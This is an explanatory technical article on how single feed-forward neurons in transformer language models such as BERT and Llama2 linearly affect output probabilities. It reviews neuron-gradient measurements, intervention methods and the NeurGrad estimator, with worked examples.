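# Linear control of single neurons in language models and what it shows about their role

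## What a neuron is and what it means for one to represent something

A large language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. Nearly all are transformers, which pass the text through a stack of layers, each containing thousands of simple units called neurons. While the model runs, every neuron takes a numerical value, its activation. Researchers can overwrite that value, let the model finish its computation and see how the prediction changes. Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga (2024), in *Neuron Empirical Gradient*, did this in seven models and found that the probability of the correct word usually changes nearly in proportion to the change in activation. They measured the slope of this relationship and argued that such slopes capture a model's knowledge and language skills. Whether a neuron's effect on the output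 is evidence of what the neuron represents depends on how the model computes and on what "represents" means.

### One token through a feed-forward block

A transformer first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and gives each token a vector, a long list of numbers. In Llama2-7B, an open model from Meta, the list has 4,096 entries. Each layer then updates each vector in two steps. An attention block brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward block, also known as an MLP (multilayer perceptron), processes each token position separately. Each block computes a new vector and adds it to the old one. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines the vector at any depth as the running sum of everything the earlier components have produced. Researchers call this sum the residual stream.

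The neurons sit inside the feed-forward block. Take the prompt "The capital of Japan is" and the position of its last token. The block receives the residual stream at that position, rescaled to a standard size; call the result x. In the plain form of the block, which BERT (a 2018 Google model that fills in blanks) and GPT-2 use, the computation is

FFN(x) = GELU(xK + b) V

where K and V are tables of weights that training has fixed and b is a list of constants. For a single neuron it comes down to two steps:

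activation a = GELU(k · x + b)
contribution to the residual stream = a × v

The neuron multiplies each entry of its input vector x by a weight from its own list k, adds up the products and a constant b, and passes the sum through the function GELU. The result, called the activation, scales the neuron's write vector v, and the block adds the scaled vector to the residual stream. The write vector is the same for every input, so only the activation varies from token to token. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, therefore treated a block's output as a sum of small updates, one per write vector, many of which raise the model's scores for a recognisable family of words.

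GELU multiplies its input z by the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below z. Large positive inputs pass through almost unchanged (2 becomes 1.95), and large negative inputs shrink to almost nothing (−3 becomes −0.004). Between these extremes, the output dips as low as about −0.17. A plain neuron can therefore add a lot of its write vector but subtract only a little. Since the weighted sum tends to be below zero on most tokens, the typical activation is a small negative number. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, found this pattern most clearly in the 1–5% of neurons that reappear when the same model is trained again from a different random start. These neurons have strongly negative constants, and their weighted sums are below zero nearly all the time but occasionally jump to a high value. The sums of the other neurons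 are distributed more like a bell curve.

The small negative values may serve a function. *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025) reports that clamping only the negative inputs to the activation function in a small group of neurons harmed the model's grammar far more than doing the same to randomly chosen neurons.

### Gated neurons

Most recent open models use a different block. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tested versions in which two weighted sums feed each neuron, one of them acting as a gate on the other. The variant that Llama uses, SwiGLU, is

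FFN(x) = (Swish(xG) ⊗ xU) V

where ⊗ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. For one neuron with gate weights g and linear weights u, the activation is Swish(g · x) × (u · x), and the write vector works as before. Swish resembles GELU, with a slightly deeper dip to about −0.28. In Shazeer's test on a mid-sized model the gated form lowered the prediction error on unseen text (log-perplexity) from 1.677 to 1.636, a gain for which the paper offers no explanation beyond "divine benevolence". According to *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026), SwiGLU has since become standard in open models such as Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2.

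Gating changes what the sign of an activation can be. The second factor, u · x, passes through no function at all and can be as negative as it likes, so an open gate lets large values of either sign through:

| Gate sum | Linear sum | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| +3 | +2 | +5.7 |
| +3 | −2 | −5.7 |
| −1 | +2 | −0.5 |
| −1 | −2 | +0.5 |

A gated neuron can therefore add its write vector to the residual stream on one input and subtract it, at equal strength, on another. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, describe a neuron in OLMo-7B that promotes the word "when" by activating negatively. They also point out that flipping the signs of both u and v changes the sign of every activation but leaves the vector the neuron adds unchanged. The sign of a gated neuron's activation is therefore partly a matter of convention,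 since whether raising the activation promotes a given word depends on which of the two equivalent descriptions training produced.

A neuron's positive and negative activations can also come from quite different inputs. When the gate is well open, Swish(g · x) is close to g · x, so the activation is close to the product of g · x and u · x. This product is large and positive when x lines up with u + g, and large and negative when x lines up with g − u. These two directions are nearly at right angles. For this reason, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) count each gated neuron as two features, one per sign, in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*.

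The extra table of weights takes up memory, and designers usually compensate by shrinking the hidden layer by about a third. Llama2-7B, for example, has 11,008 neurons per layer, compared with the 16,384 it would have at four times the width of its residual stream, a common ratio in plain models. Its 32 layers have 352,256 neurons in total. The smaller BERT model has 12 layers of 3,072, or 36,864, and Llama2-70B has about 2.3 million. Llama2-7B thus has 86 neurons for every dimension of the residual stream they all write to, so their write vectors cannot all point in unrelated directions, and one neuron may represent several things at once (superposition).

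Some papers use "neuron" for a coordinate of the residual stream or of a word's vector. Here it means one coordinate of the feed-forward block's hidden layer, after the nonlinearity and, in gated models, after the multiplication. One reason to prefer this unit, given by Arora and colleagues, is that the nonlinearity acts on each hidden coordinate separately, which makes a model more likely to align meaningful quantities with single coordinates. They find nothing comparable for the block's output.

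### From the residual stream to a probability

After the last layer, the model rescales the final vector and compares it with one stored vector for each token in its vocabulary. Each comparison gives a single score, the token's logit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total. If there were only three tokens, with logits 5, 4 and 1, their probabilities would be 72%, 27% and 1.3%. Adding one to the first logit would raise that token's probability from 72% to 88%, while adding one to the third instead would raise its probability from 1.3% to 3.5%. The effect of a given change in a token's logit on its probability therefore depends on its current logit and those of the other tokens.

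A neuron can affect the logits directly or through later layers. Its output stays in the residual stream and, at the end, directly raises the logits of tokens whose stored vectors point the same way. Its output is also an input to the attention heads and neurons in later layers, and changes what they compute. A neuron in the final layer has only the direct route, while a neuron in an early layer has dozens of layers after it that can amplify, redirect or cancel its contribution. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that favour no particular word but act through the final rescaling to make the whole prediction more or less spread out.

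### Three questions in one

Asking what a neuron represents can mean asking which inputs activate it. The usual way to find out is to run a large amount of text through the model, collect the passages where the neuron's activation is highest, and look for what they share. Gurnee and colleagues used this method to find a neuron that activates almost exactly when the previous token contains a comma.

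A neuron can also be described by its effect on the output. Researchers can find this effect by comparing the neuron's write vector with the stored token vectors, or by changing its activation and recording the new probabilities. Judging by its weights, another GPT-2 neuron lowers the probability of whole numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are years in most text. This kind of description covers what would happen if the activation were high, and researchers can find it without knowing when, or whether, the activation is ever high.

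The third question is whether the model relies on the neuron in ordinary use. To test this, experimenters remove the neuron's contribution on normal text and check whether the model's predictions get worse. Some set the activation to zero. Arora and colleagues mainly set it to its average over a dataset, because the rest of the model may rarely receive a zero from that neuron.

A hypothetical neuron shows how much the answers can differ. Suppose a neuron activates strongly on cooking recipes and hardly at all elsewhere. Its write vector mainly signals to later layers that a quantity is coming, which makes "grams" and "cups" likelier. By chance, the vector also points slightly towards the token "Tokyo". On the prompt about the capital of Japan, the neuron's activation is 0.2 and "Tokyo" has a probability of 40%. If an experimenter raises the activation in steps to 10.2, the probability climbs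 steadily to 46%, a slope of 0.6 percentage points per unit. If the experimenter sets the activation to zero instead, the probability falls to about 39.9%.

This neuron's inputs suggest that it is a recipe neuron, but its measured effect on this prompt makes it a reliable Tokyo neuron. The model uses it to predict quantities, and it plays almost no part in recalling Japan's capital. All three measurements are correct. The slope gives the effect of each unit of activation, while the neuron's contribution in ordinary use is roughly the slope multiplied by its actual activation on that prompt, which here is tiny.

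Philosophers and probing researchers have made similar distinctions. In 2023 Harding proposed criteria for speaking of representation in language models. One is that the system must perform its task using the information that a pattern of activations carries about some property. This is close to the third question above. Another is that the pattern must be able, at least in principle, to misrepresent the property. *Representation in large language models* (2025) reviews these criteria and rejects the misrepresentation requirement, arguing that misrepresentation explains nothing by itself. It also objects that tying the criteria to particular tasks makes them less general. In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (2021), where a neuron is an entry of a word's vector, Antverg and Belinkov made the related point that the information one can read out of neurons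 overlaps with the information the model uses but is not the same.

### Knowledge neurons and skill neurons

The research on which the slope work builds began with facts. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, gave BERT fill-in-the-blank prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is ___" and scored every feed-forward neuron by its contribution to the correct answer. The score for a neuron with activation w̄ is

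Attr = w̄ × ∫₀¹ P′(αw̄) dα

where P′ is the rate at which the probability of the right answer changes with the activation. In words: slide the activation from zero up to its actual value, and add up the change in probability along the way. The researchers kept neurons that scored high across most of several differently worded prompts for the same fact, which left about four neurons per fact.

Setting these neurons to zero cut the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, compared with 1.5% for neurons picked by activation alone. Doubling them raised it by 31%. Part of the first result is built into the method, because the integral for a single neuron is by definition the probability lost when that neuron is set to zero. Two other findings are more independent of the method. Pairs of facts about different relations shared only 0.09 knowledge neurons on average. In sentences from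 the web, the neurons were more active when the text mentioned both halves of the fact (0.49) than when it mentioned only one (0.02).

*Finding Skill Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer-based Language Models* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2022) reports a search for neurons tied to whole tasks rather than single facts. Wang and colleagues trained a short artificial prefix for RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, on each of seven classification tasks, such as telling positive from negative reviews. They then measured how well each neuron's activation on the prefix, above or below its average, predicted the right label. A neuron that was reliably low for positive reviews counted as much as one that was reliably high. On the two-way sentiment tasks, the best single neuron was right about 92% of the time, as good as the full model with its trained prefix. On one of the other tasks, neurons reached only 56%,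 against 70% for the full model. Adding random noise to the top-ranked neurons hurt performance far more than adding it to random ones. Wang and colleagues concluded that the neurons encode skills. Their ranking rests on the first question, what activates a neuron, and the noise test bears on the third.

Such methods had to be adapted for gated models, because a gated neuron has two factors that can be varied, while a plain neuron has a single activation. In *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts*, Chen, Dejl and Toni (2025) varied the linear factor and left the gate alone, since that identified better neurons in Llama2-7B. They scored each method by the ratio of its neurons' effect on the target question to their effect on unrelated questions. On school subjects such as biology and physics, the earlier form of knowledge attribution scored 1.0, which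 means its neurons were not selective. Their own version, which discounts neurons that turn up for many questions, scored 4.4 when they boosted the neurons and 5.6 when they suppressed them.

All of these methods produce a ranked list of the few neurons that matter most for a fact or a task. The list doesn't show what the other several hundred thousand neurons do. It also doesn't predict how far a probability will move for a given change in activation, which anyone hoping to edit a model's knowledge through its neurons would need to know. Zhao and colleagues criticized the earlier work for this. They turned the second question into a measurement by asking, for any neuron, prompt and target token, how much the token's probability rises or falls when the neuron's activation shifts by a given amount.

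## Measuring how the output responds to one neuron

To track a single probability, an experimenter needs a question that the model can answer correctly in one token. Zhao and colleagues took their questions from MyriadLAMA, a set of factual prompts that two of them published with a co-author in 2024. It words each fact in many ways, so the results depend less on any one phrasing. They gave BERT sentences with a gap, such as "[MASK] is the capital of Japan", where the target token is "Tokyo". Llama2 continues text instead of filling gaps, so they instructed it to answer with one token.

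The researchers tested seven models: three versions of BERT, three sizes of Llama2, and Qwen2.5-7B. For each, they randomly drew 1,000 prompts that the model already answered correctly. The slopes therefore describe facts that a model can recall, and they don't show whether a neuron could supply a fact that the model gets wrong. Because the models split words into tokens differently, each has its own set of usable prompts, and Zhao and colleagues warn against comparing results across models.

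### One neuron, a hundred runs

The measurement uses one prompt, one neuron and one target token. An unmodified run of the model gives the neuron's activation a and the target token's probability p. The experimenter then changes the activation by δ, the activation shift, and runs the later layers with the changed value. The output shift, Δp, is the new probability minus p. Zhao and colleagues varied δ from −10 to 10 in steps of 0.2, which takes 100 runs besides the unmodified one.

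Sweeping one neuron takes little compute, but sweeping every neuron in Llama2-7B would be impractical, taking about 35 million runs for a single prompt and target token. The researchers therefore sampled neurons. To estimate how many respond linearly, they drew 100 neurons for each of the 1,000 prompts, or 100,000 neuron-prompt pairs per model. For Llama2-70B they used only 200 prompts.

A range of ±10 is wide compared with neurons' usual activations. An earlier report, *Linear Effect of Neuron Activations in Transformer-based Language Models* (Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga, 2024), gives the typical extremes. In the smallest BERT, the lowest activation averaged −0.17 and the highest 4.83, with a mean of −0.04. In Llama2-7B, the corresponding figures were −21.6, 7.13 and 0. GELU cannot produce a value below −0.17, so shifting a BERT neuron from −0.04 by −2 gives it a value it could never reach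 by itself. The same is true of nearly every BERT neuron in the lower half of the sweep. The test still measures how the layers after the neuron respond to any amount of its write vector, including amounts the neuron cannot produce.

### From measurements to a slope

Zhao and colleagues call a neuron linear, for a given prompt and token, if the Pearson correlation between activation shift and output shift is at least 0.95 in absolute value for shifts within ±2. The correlation is

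r = Σ(δ − δ̄)(Δp − Δp̄) / √( Σ(δ − δ̄)² × Σ(Δp − Δp̄)² )

where a bar marks an average over the measured points. It equals 1 or −1 when the points lie exactly on a sloping line, and it is near 0 when the best straight line through them is flat.

The slope comes from a linear regression through the origin. The line has to pass through the origin because a shift of zero changes nothing. The formula is

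NEG = Σ(δ × Δp) / Σ(δ²)

and its result is the neuron empirical gradient. An invented neuron with five measurements shows the arithmetic:

| Activation shift δ | Output shift Δp | δ × Δp | δ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −0.019 | 0.038 | 4 |
| −1 | −0.010 | 0.010 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.021 | 0.042 | 4 |
| Sum | | 0.100 | 10 |

The slope is 0.100 / 10 = 0.010, so each unit of activation adds about one percentage point to the target's probability. The correlation is 0.9994, and the neuron easily passes the linearity test. The two outermost points contribute 0.080 of the 0.100 in the numerator because regression through the origin gives large shifts more weight. If the response bends at the ends of the range, the bend therefore affects the slope more than the behaviour near zero does.

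The slope depends on the neuron, the prompt and the token. For the same token, a neuron has different slopes on different prompts, sometimes with opposite signs. Because the probabilities of all tokens add up to one, a neuron's slopes over the whole vocabulary sum to zero on any given prompt. A neuron that promotes "Tokyo" on this prompt therefore demotes at least one other token.

### How many neurons are linear, and in which direction

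In six of the seven models, between 92% and 97% of the sampled neurons passed the test, but in Qwen2.5-7B only 65% did. Qwen2.5 uses the same kind of gated neuron as Llama2, so the design of the block doesn't explain the gap. In all seven models, the output responds linearly to most of the sampled neurons over ±2. On average, the correlation weakens as the range widens, but it stays fairly strong out to ±10.

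A neuron has positive polarity for a token if raising its activation raises the token's probability, and negative polarity if raising it lowers the probability. When the activation is negative, "raising" needs a careful definition, which matters when slopes are calculated instead of measured. Neurons split almost evenly between the two polarities. In the three BERT models, between 49.96% and 50.19% of neurons were positive. In Llama2-7B, 46.0% were positive and 45.9% negative, and the two larger Llama2 models were just as balanced.

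To strengthen an answer, Dai and colleagues doubled the activations of their knowledge neurons. Methods of this kind look only for neurons that help when their activations go up, but Zhao and colleagues point out that about half of all neurons help when their activations go down.

We can learn less from the even split about how models store knowledge. Write vectors unrelated to Tokyo would still change the probability of "Tokyo" very slightly, raising it about as often as lowering it. In gated models, the sign is also partly a matter of convention. A strong imbalance would have been more surprising.

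### Slopes everywhere

Zhao and colleagues also asked whether a few neurons have nearly all of the influence. They estimated the slope of every neuron on 1,000 prompts with NeurGrad, a shortcut that needs only one backward pass, then ranked the neurons by the size of the slope and added up the sizes from largest to smallest. The running total rises steadily until the last neurons are added, whereas it would rise sharply and then flatten if a handful of neurons dominated. Zhao and colleagues concluded in the 2024 report that there are no "decisive" knowledge neurons, and that a model's recall of a fact depends on a balance among many neurons, which different combinations of activations could reproduce.

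The measurement doesn't fully support this conclusion. A neuron can have a sizeable slope and still contribute almost nothing to the ordinary prediction because its activation is small, as with the invented recipe neuron. Dai and colleagues, who found about four neurons per fact, ranked neurons by a score that includes the activation. Slopes can be spread over the whole network while the contributions come from a few neurons, so the two findings don't contradict each other.

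The linear neurons are also spread across layers and prompts, according to two generality scores in the 2024 report. Each score multiplies the share of layers (or prompts) that contain a linear neuron by a measure of evenness, which is one minus the ratio of the variance of the counts to the largest possible variance. The layer scores were between 0.95 and 0.98, and the prompt scores were 0.9999.

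These scores make the spread look more even than it is, because they compare the variance with its largest possible value, which occurs when one layer holds every linear neuron. If half the layers in a 12-layer model held three times as many linear neurons as the other half, the evenness would still be 0.98. With 1,000 prompts in place of 12 layers, the same threefold difference would give 0.9997. The scores rule out a model whose linear neurons are all in a few places, but they are too insensitive to show differences of an ordinary size.

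### What a correlation of 0.95 leaves open

Pearson's r measures how closely points follow a line, not how steep the line is. If every output shift in the worked example were divided by 10,000, r would still be 0.9994, but the slope would fall to 0.000001. Shifting that neuron by its full two units would then move the target's probability from, say, 40% to 40.0002%.

The 2024 report gives the sum of the absolute gradients over all neurons as 129.7 in the smallest BERT and 0.36 in Llama2-7B. Dividing by the number of neurons gives an average of about 0.0035 for BERT and about one millionth for Llama2-7B. Shifting an average neuron by two units, which is a large shift for most neurons, therefore changes the answer's probability by roughly 0.7 percentage points in BERT and 0.0002 percentage points in Llama2-7B. More than nine in ten Llama2 neurons are "linear", meaning that the output changes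 in proportion to the shift, but for most of them the change is too small to matter on its own. Zhao and colleagues found sizeable changes when they shifted some combinations of a thousand or more Llama2 neurons at once.

Curved responses can also pass the test. Suppose a probability grew exponentially with the activation shift, as the probability of an unlikely token does when its logit rises steadily. With 21 evenly spaced points between −2 and 2, the curve would pass at a threshold of 0.95 as long as its slope grew less than about twelvefold across the range. At a threshold of 0.99, the limit would be about threefold. A neuron that passes at 0.95 therefore has a response that rises or falls fairly consistently, and a single slope describes it reasonably well, but the slope near zero could still differ several times over from the slope at the edge of the range.

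The slope also depends on the scale of the neuron's activation. In a gated model, doubling a neuron's linear weights u and halving its write vector v doubles every activation but does not change what the neuron adds to the residual stream, so the model behaves exactly as before. But the slope per unit of activation halves. A difference in slope between two neurons, or two models, can therefore reflect how training happened to divide the scale between u and v as well as a real difference in influence. One remedy is to measure the size of the vector that the shift adds relative to the size of the residual stream. *Leverage Is Not Reach* (Liu, 2026) uses this ratio as the dose of an intervention.

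### Slopes close to rounding error

Large models often run with 16 bits per number to save memory, which limits precision. Zhao and colleagues put most Llama2 gradients between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁸. The smallest number above zero that the standard 16-bit format can hold is about 6 × 10⁻⁸, so gradients at the low end of that range round to zero. This probably explains why the shares of positive and negative neurons add up to only 92% in Llama2-7B and 90% in Llama2-70B. No Llama2 neuron had an activation of exactly zero, so the missing neurons must be ones whose estimated gradient was zero, which would be strange without rounding.

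The problem is worse for the sweeps, because the gap between neighbouring 16-bit numbers widens as the numbers grow. Between 0.25 and 0.5, the gap is 0.00024. Sweeping a typical Llama2 neuron over the whole ±2 range changes a probability of 40% by a hundredth of that gap, so most such sweeps would give a flat line in 16 bits. For a slope of one millionth to reach a correlation of 0.95, the random error in each measured probability has to stay below about 0.4 millionths.

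Zhao and colleagues encountered this kind of noise in the first round of experiments, reported in 2024. Randomly chosen Llama2 neurons had weak correlations at small shifts and stronger ones as the range widened, the opposite of the pattern in BERT. They attributed this to random noise that hides small gradients, and suggested that wider ranges help because they contain more data points. But if there were only noise, adding points would lower the average absolute correlation, from about 0.18 with 21 points to 0.08 with 101. A wider range helps because a larger shift produces a larger response for the same amount of noise, so the rise in correlation is decent evidence that the slopes are real.

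Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found such errors when repeating some interventions with a different batch size and without cached computations. The experiments used three small models from 2024 and 2025 in bfloat16, another 16-bit format with fewer significant digits. The results should have been identical, but the largest discrepancies were between 0.125 and 0.5 logits, depending on the model. For a token at 40%, an error of 0.125 logits changes its probability by about three percentage points, more than ten thousand times the effect of a typical Llama2 neuron. These are worst cases, and repeated runs under the same settings may agree much better. But a sweep over one ordinary neuron in a large model needs full precision, and a linearity ratio means little unless the precision is known.

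### How the test changed between versions

Zhao and colleagues reported the linearity ratios more than once, using different tests. Their 2024 report required a correlation of at least 0.99. To get around the noise, it sampled the neurons with the largest backpropagated gradients by default, although the caption of its table of ratios describes the neurons as randomly chosen. In 2025 they lowered the threshold to 0.95, on the grounds that linearity has no strict definition, and sampled neurons at random. The same three researchers published these figures in Japanese in March 2025, in *ニューロン経験勾配によるモデル出力の制御と言語知識表現の統合* (趙, 江 and 吉永, 2025), where they state that they sampled 100 neurons per prompt at random.

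| Model | Zhao and colleagues, 2024 report: r ≥ 0.99 | 趙 and colleagues: r ≥ 0.95, random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 89.0% | 95.7% |
| BERT-large | 92.2% | 87.6% |
| BERT-wwm | 99.99% | 95.6% |
| Llama2-7B | 91.1% | 93.9% |
| Llama2-13B | 92.9% | 96.8% |
| Llama2-70B | 91.8% | 92.1% |

Lowering the threshold should raise the ratios, and testing random neurons instead of the strongest ones should lower them, especially in Llama2, where noise had previously obscured the effects of random neurons. The two changes seem to have roughly cancelled out. But a lower threshold can't explain why random Llama2 neurons went from weak correlations at small shifts to a pass rate above 90%. Running the models in higher precision could explain it, though this is a guess.

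The peer-reviewed version of July 2025 puts BERT-large among the six models above 92%, up from 88% in March, and adds the much lower figure for Qwen2.5-7B. These changes don't cast doubt on the basic finding that most single neurons have a smooth, nearly proportional effect. But the last few percentage points of a figure like "94% of neurons" aren't very reliable, because they depend on the cutoff, which neurons are sampled and probably the number format.

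### Other ways to change an activation

Most researchers who intervene on neurons don't sweep a range. They make one change and look at the result. Every such change amounts to some activation shift, so a slope gives a prediction for each of them. Take a neuron with an activation of 2.5 on the prompt at hand, an average of 2.4 over similar prompts and a slope of 0.010:

| Intervention | New activation | Activation shift | Predicted output shift |
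|---|---|---|---|
| Add 1 | 3.5 | +1 | +0.010 |
| Fix at 5 | 5 | +2.5 | +0.025 |
| Halve | 1.25 | −1.25 | −0.0125 |
| Set to the average | 2.4 | −0.1 | −0.001 |
| Set to zero | 0 | −2.5 | −0.025 |
| Flip the sign | −2.5 | −5 | −0.050 |

The predictions are only as good as the linear approximation, which is less safe for the larger shifts.

Adding to a neuron's activation and fixing it at a value are equivalent for a single prompt and position. Liu treats them as one operation because both move the residual stream along the neuron's write vector. Google's Gemma-2 and Gemma-3 are exceptions because they rescale the output of the feed-forward block before adding it to the residual stream, which limits how far the neuron can move the stream, however high its activation is set. Over many prompts, the two operations differ in any model, because adding a constant preserves the activation's variation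 between inputs, while fixing it at one value removes that variation.

Scaling multiplies a neuron's activation a by a factor β, so the shift is (β − 1) × a. It changes strongly active neurons the most and has no effect on a neuron at zero. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) applied a range of factors to a small set of critical neurons in two 70B models and found that β = 0, which switches the neurons off, damaged the models' predictions most. Scaling can also be made permanent, because multiplying a neuron's write vector by β in the stored weights has the same effect as scaling its activation by β on every input. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) used such edits to stop models from repeating themselves endlessly. Removing the write vectors of selected neurons worked best in two of the models. In a smaller one, removal left some loops behind, and flipping the sign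 of a single neuron in layer 10 eliminated them. This makes sense if the response is roughly linear, since flipping the sign produces twice the shift that zeroing does.

Zeroing is the most common intervention and the easiest to misread, because zero may not be a normal value for the neuron. Yavuz tested Qwen3-0.6B on ten two-option questions about capitals and chose 12 neurons whose removal did the most harm. Setting them to zero cut the gap between the logits of the right and wrong options by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had no effect. Replacing each neuron's activation with its value on a different capital question, a method called resampling, barely changed the gap, and setting the neurons to their average over the other questions made no difference.

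Zeroing had a larger effect than resampling because it changed the activations about twenty times as much. These neurons had a typical activation size of 2.53 and typically differed by only 0.12 from their average over the other questions. With the same slopes, an effect of 27% under zeroing implies an effect of around 1% under resampling, which is close to what Yavuz measured. The neurons had steep slopes and carried a nearly constant signal that the model's answer depended on. These tests give no evidence that the signal was related to Paris or Stockholm.

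Resampling can disrupt a model more than setting neurons to zero. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024), Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama disabled random halves of the attention neurons in several models. These neurons are coordinates inside the attention blocks, not the feed-forward neurons discussed here. Mistral 7B normally predicted the next token correctly 60% of the time. Setting half of the neurons to zero reduced this to 48%, using their averages gave 50%, and using their most common values gave 51%. Replacing them with values from random text reduced accuracy to between 18% and 27%. Most attention neurons vary symmetrically around zero, so zero is an ordinary value for them, while a value from random text is more disruptive. By contrast, zero was far from the usual value of Yavuz's feed-forward neurons, and their replacement values came from a question of the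 same type.

Researchers don't agree on whether to set a neuron to zero or to its average by default. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) compared the two in models that score the answers of other models, and chose zeroing because the results varied less. Arora and colleagues mainly use the average. Another option is to change a neuron only when its activation falls within a chosen range. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) reports that this disturbed the model's other abilities much less than zeroing, dampening or averaging the neuron regardless of its activation.

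Unlike these interventions, the sweep measures the response curve itself, at least up to ±10, so their effects can be read off it. A single replacement gives only one point on the curve, and the experimenter has to assume the rest. However, the sweep treats all activation values alike, including those the neuron never produces on real text.

### Newer models

There seems to be no published repeat of the sweep on a model released in 2025 or 2026. Yavuz intervened on single neurons in Qwen3 and Gemma-3, both from 2025, but used fixed replacement values and did not trace a curve. The closest thing to a replication is *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026), which describes steering Llama-3.1-8B, a 2024 model, along directions in the residual stream instead of changing single neurons. The directions were linked to five moral values, such as care and fairness, and were tested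 at a range of strengths. For all five, a straight line accounted for at least 90% of the variation in the model's response, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.95, the threshold Zhao and colleagues chose. Unlike a randomly drawn neuron, however, a steering direction is chosen for its effect on one behaviour. For ordinary neurons, the 65% in Qwen2.5-7B is still the most recent figure, and nobody has shown whether it reflects newer models in general, rounding error or something particular to Qwen.

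## Estimating the slope from a single backward pass

To map whole models, Zhao and colleagues needed to estimate slopes without sweeping, because a sweep takes 100 runs for each combination of neuron, prompt and token. They compared three existing methods with their own, NeurGrad.

### Four estimators

The method that takes the least computation is backpropagation, which developers also use to train models. A program runs the model once, keeps the intermediate values, and then uses calculus to work backwards from the probability of "Tokyo" and find how fast that probability changes with each value. One backward pass gives the rate of change for every neuron.

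Suppose one unit of a final-layer neuron's activation adds 0.03 to the logit of "Tokyo" and leaves the other logits unchanged. When "Tokyo" has a probability of 40%, its probability rises at a rate of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 per unit of its own logit, and therefore at 0.24 × 0.03 = 0.0072, or 0.72 percentage points, per unit of activation. For a neuron in an earlier layer, the backward pass multiplies such rates along each route through the later layers and adds the products to get the gradient. Each target token needs its own backward pass, so comparing four possible answers takes four passes.

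Dai and colleagues found knowledge neurons by scoring neurons with integrated gradients. In practice, a program approximates the integral with a sum. It takes the gradient at evenly spaced steps between zero and the neuron's actual activation, averages these gradients, and multiplies the average by the activation to get the neuron's approximate contribution.

Log-probability increase, which Yu and Ananiadou proposed in 2024, also scores a neuron by the difference its presence makes, but on a logarithmic scale. *NEAT* (2025) uses a version of it as a baseline, where the score is the token's log-probability in the normal run minus its log-probability with the neuron removed. If removing a neuron lowers the probability of "Tokyo" from 40% to 39.9%, the score is 0.0025.

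NeurGrad is the backpropagated gradient with one correction:

NeurGrad = gradient × sign(a)

where sign(a) is 1 for a positive activation and −1 for a negative one. Zhao and colleagues arrived at it by comparing gradients with measured slopes. The sizes agreed closely, with an average correlation of 0.961 between the absolute values, but the direction of the slope depended on the sign of the activation as well as the sign of the gradient.

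### How close the estimates come

Zhao and colleagues tested the estimators using 100 random neurons on each of 1,000 prompts. For each neuron, they measured the slope with shifts of up to ±2 and computed each estimate. The table gives the correlation between the estimated and measured slopes and the average size of the error, in probability per unit of activation.

| Model | Correlation: gradient | Correlation: integrated gradients | Correlation: NeurGrad | Error: gradient | Error: integrated gradients | Error: NeurGrad |
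|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | −0.89 | 0.74 | 0.9998 | 6.1 × 10⁻³ | 3.0 × 10⁻³ | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| BERT-large | −0.93 | 0.72 | 0.996 | 4.6 × 10⁻³ | 2.1 × 10⁻³ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ |
| BERT-wwm | −0.89 | 0.86 | 0.999 | 4.5 × 10⁻³ | 2.2 × 10⁻³ | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Llama2-7B | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.81 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Llama2-13B | −0.20 | 0.73 | 0.997 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
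| Llama2-70B | 0.03 | not run | 1.000 | 5.9 × 10⁻⁷ | not run | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ |

The log-probability increase method reached 0.65 on Llama2-7B and 0.11 on Llama2-13B. Its released code works only with Llama2. Integrated gradients needed too much memory to run on Llama2-70B.

NeurGrad is also fast. On Llama2-7B it averaged 0.161 seconds per run, compared with 0.149 for the raw gradient, 6.1 for log-probability increase and 19.3 for integrated gradients.

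NeurGrad was least accurate on Llama2-7B, with a correlation of 0.81. If a neuron's response curves within ±2, the slope of the best-fit line over that range may differ from the gradient at the starting point. Rounding error in the sweeps would also lower the correlation.

The Llama2 correlations are less stable than their precision implies. In the 2024 report, Zhao and colleagues gave 0.98 for Llama2-7B and 0.78 for Llama2-70B, so the smaller model went from best to worst between versions. Llama2 slopes range over several orders of magnitude, so the correlation depends mainly on the largest ones, and a few bad measurements can change it a lot.

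On Llama2-7B, integrated gradients had a slightly smaller average error than NeurGrad, but neither had a smaller error than guessing a slope of zero for every neuron. The average error of that guess equals the average size of the slopes, which is about 10⁻⁶ in Llama2-7B. In the three BERT models, guessing zero would give errors of roughly 0.0035, 0.0022 and 0.0022. Integrated gradients had errors of 0.0030, 0.0021 and 0.0022, while NeurGrad's were between 11 and 135 times smaller than those of the zero guess. Integrated gradients estimates the slope poorly because it was designed to measure the neuron's contribution. It multiplies the gradient by the activation, which in BERT is usually close to zero, so its scores are also close to zero.

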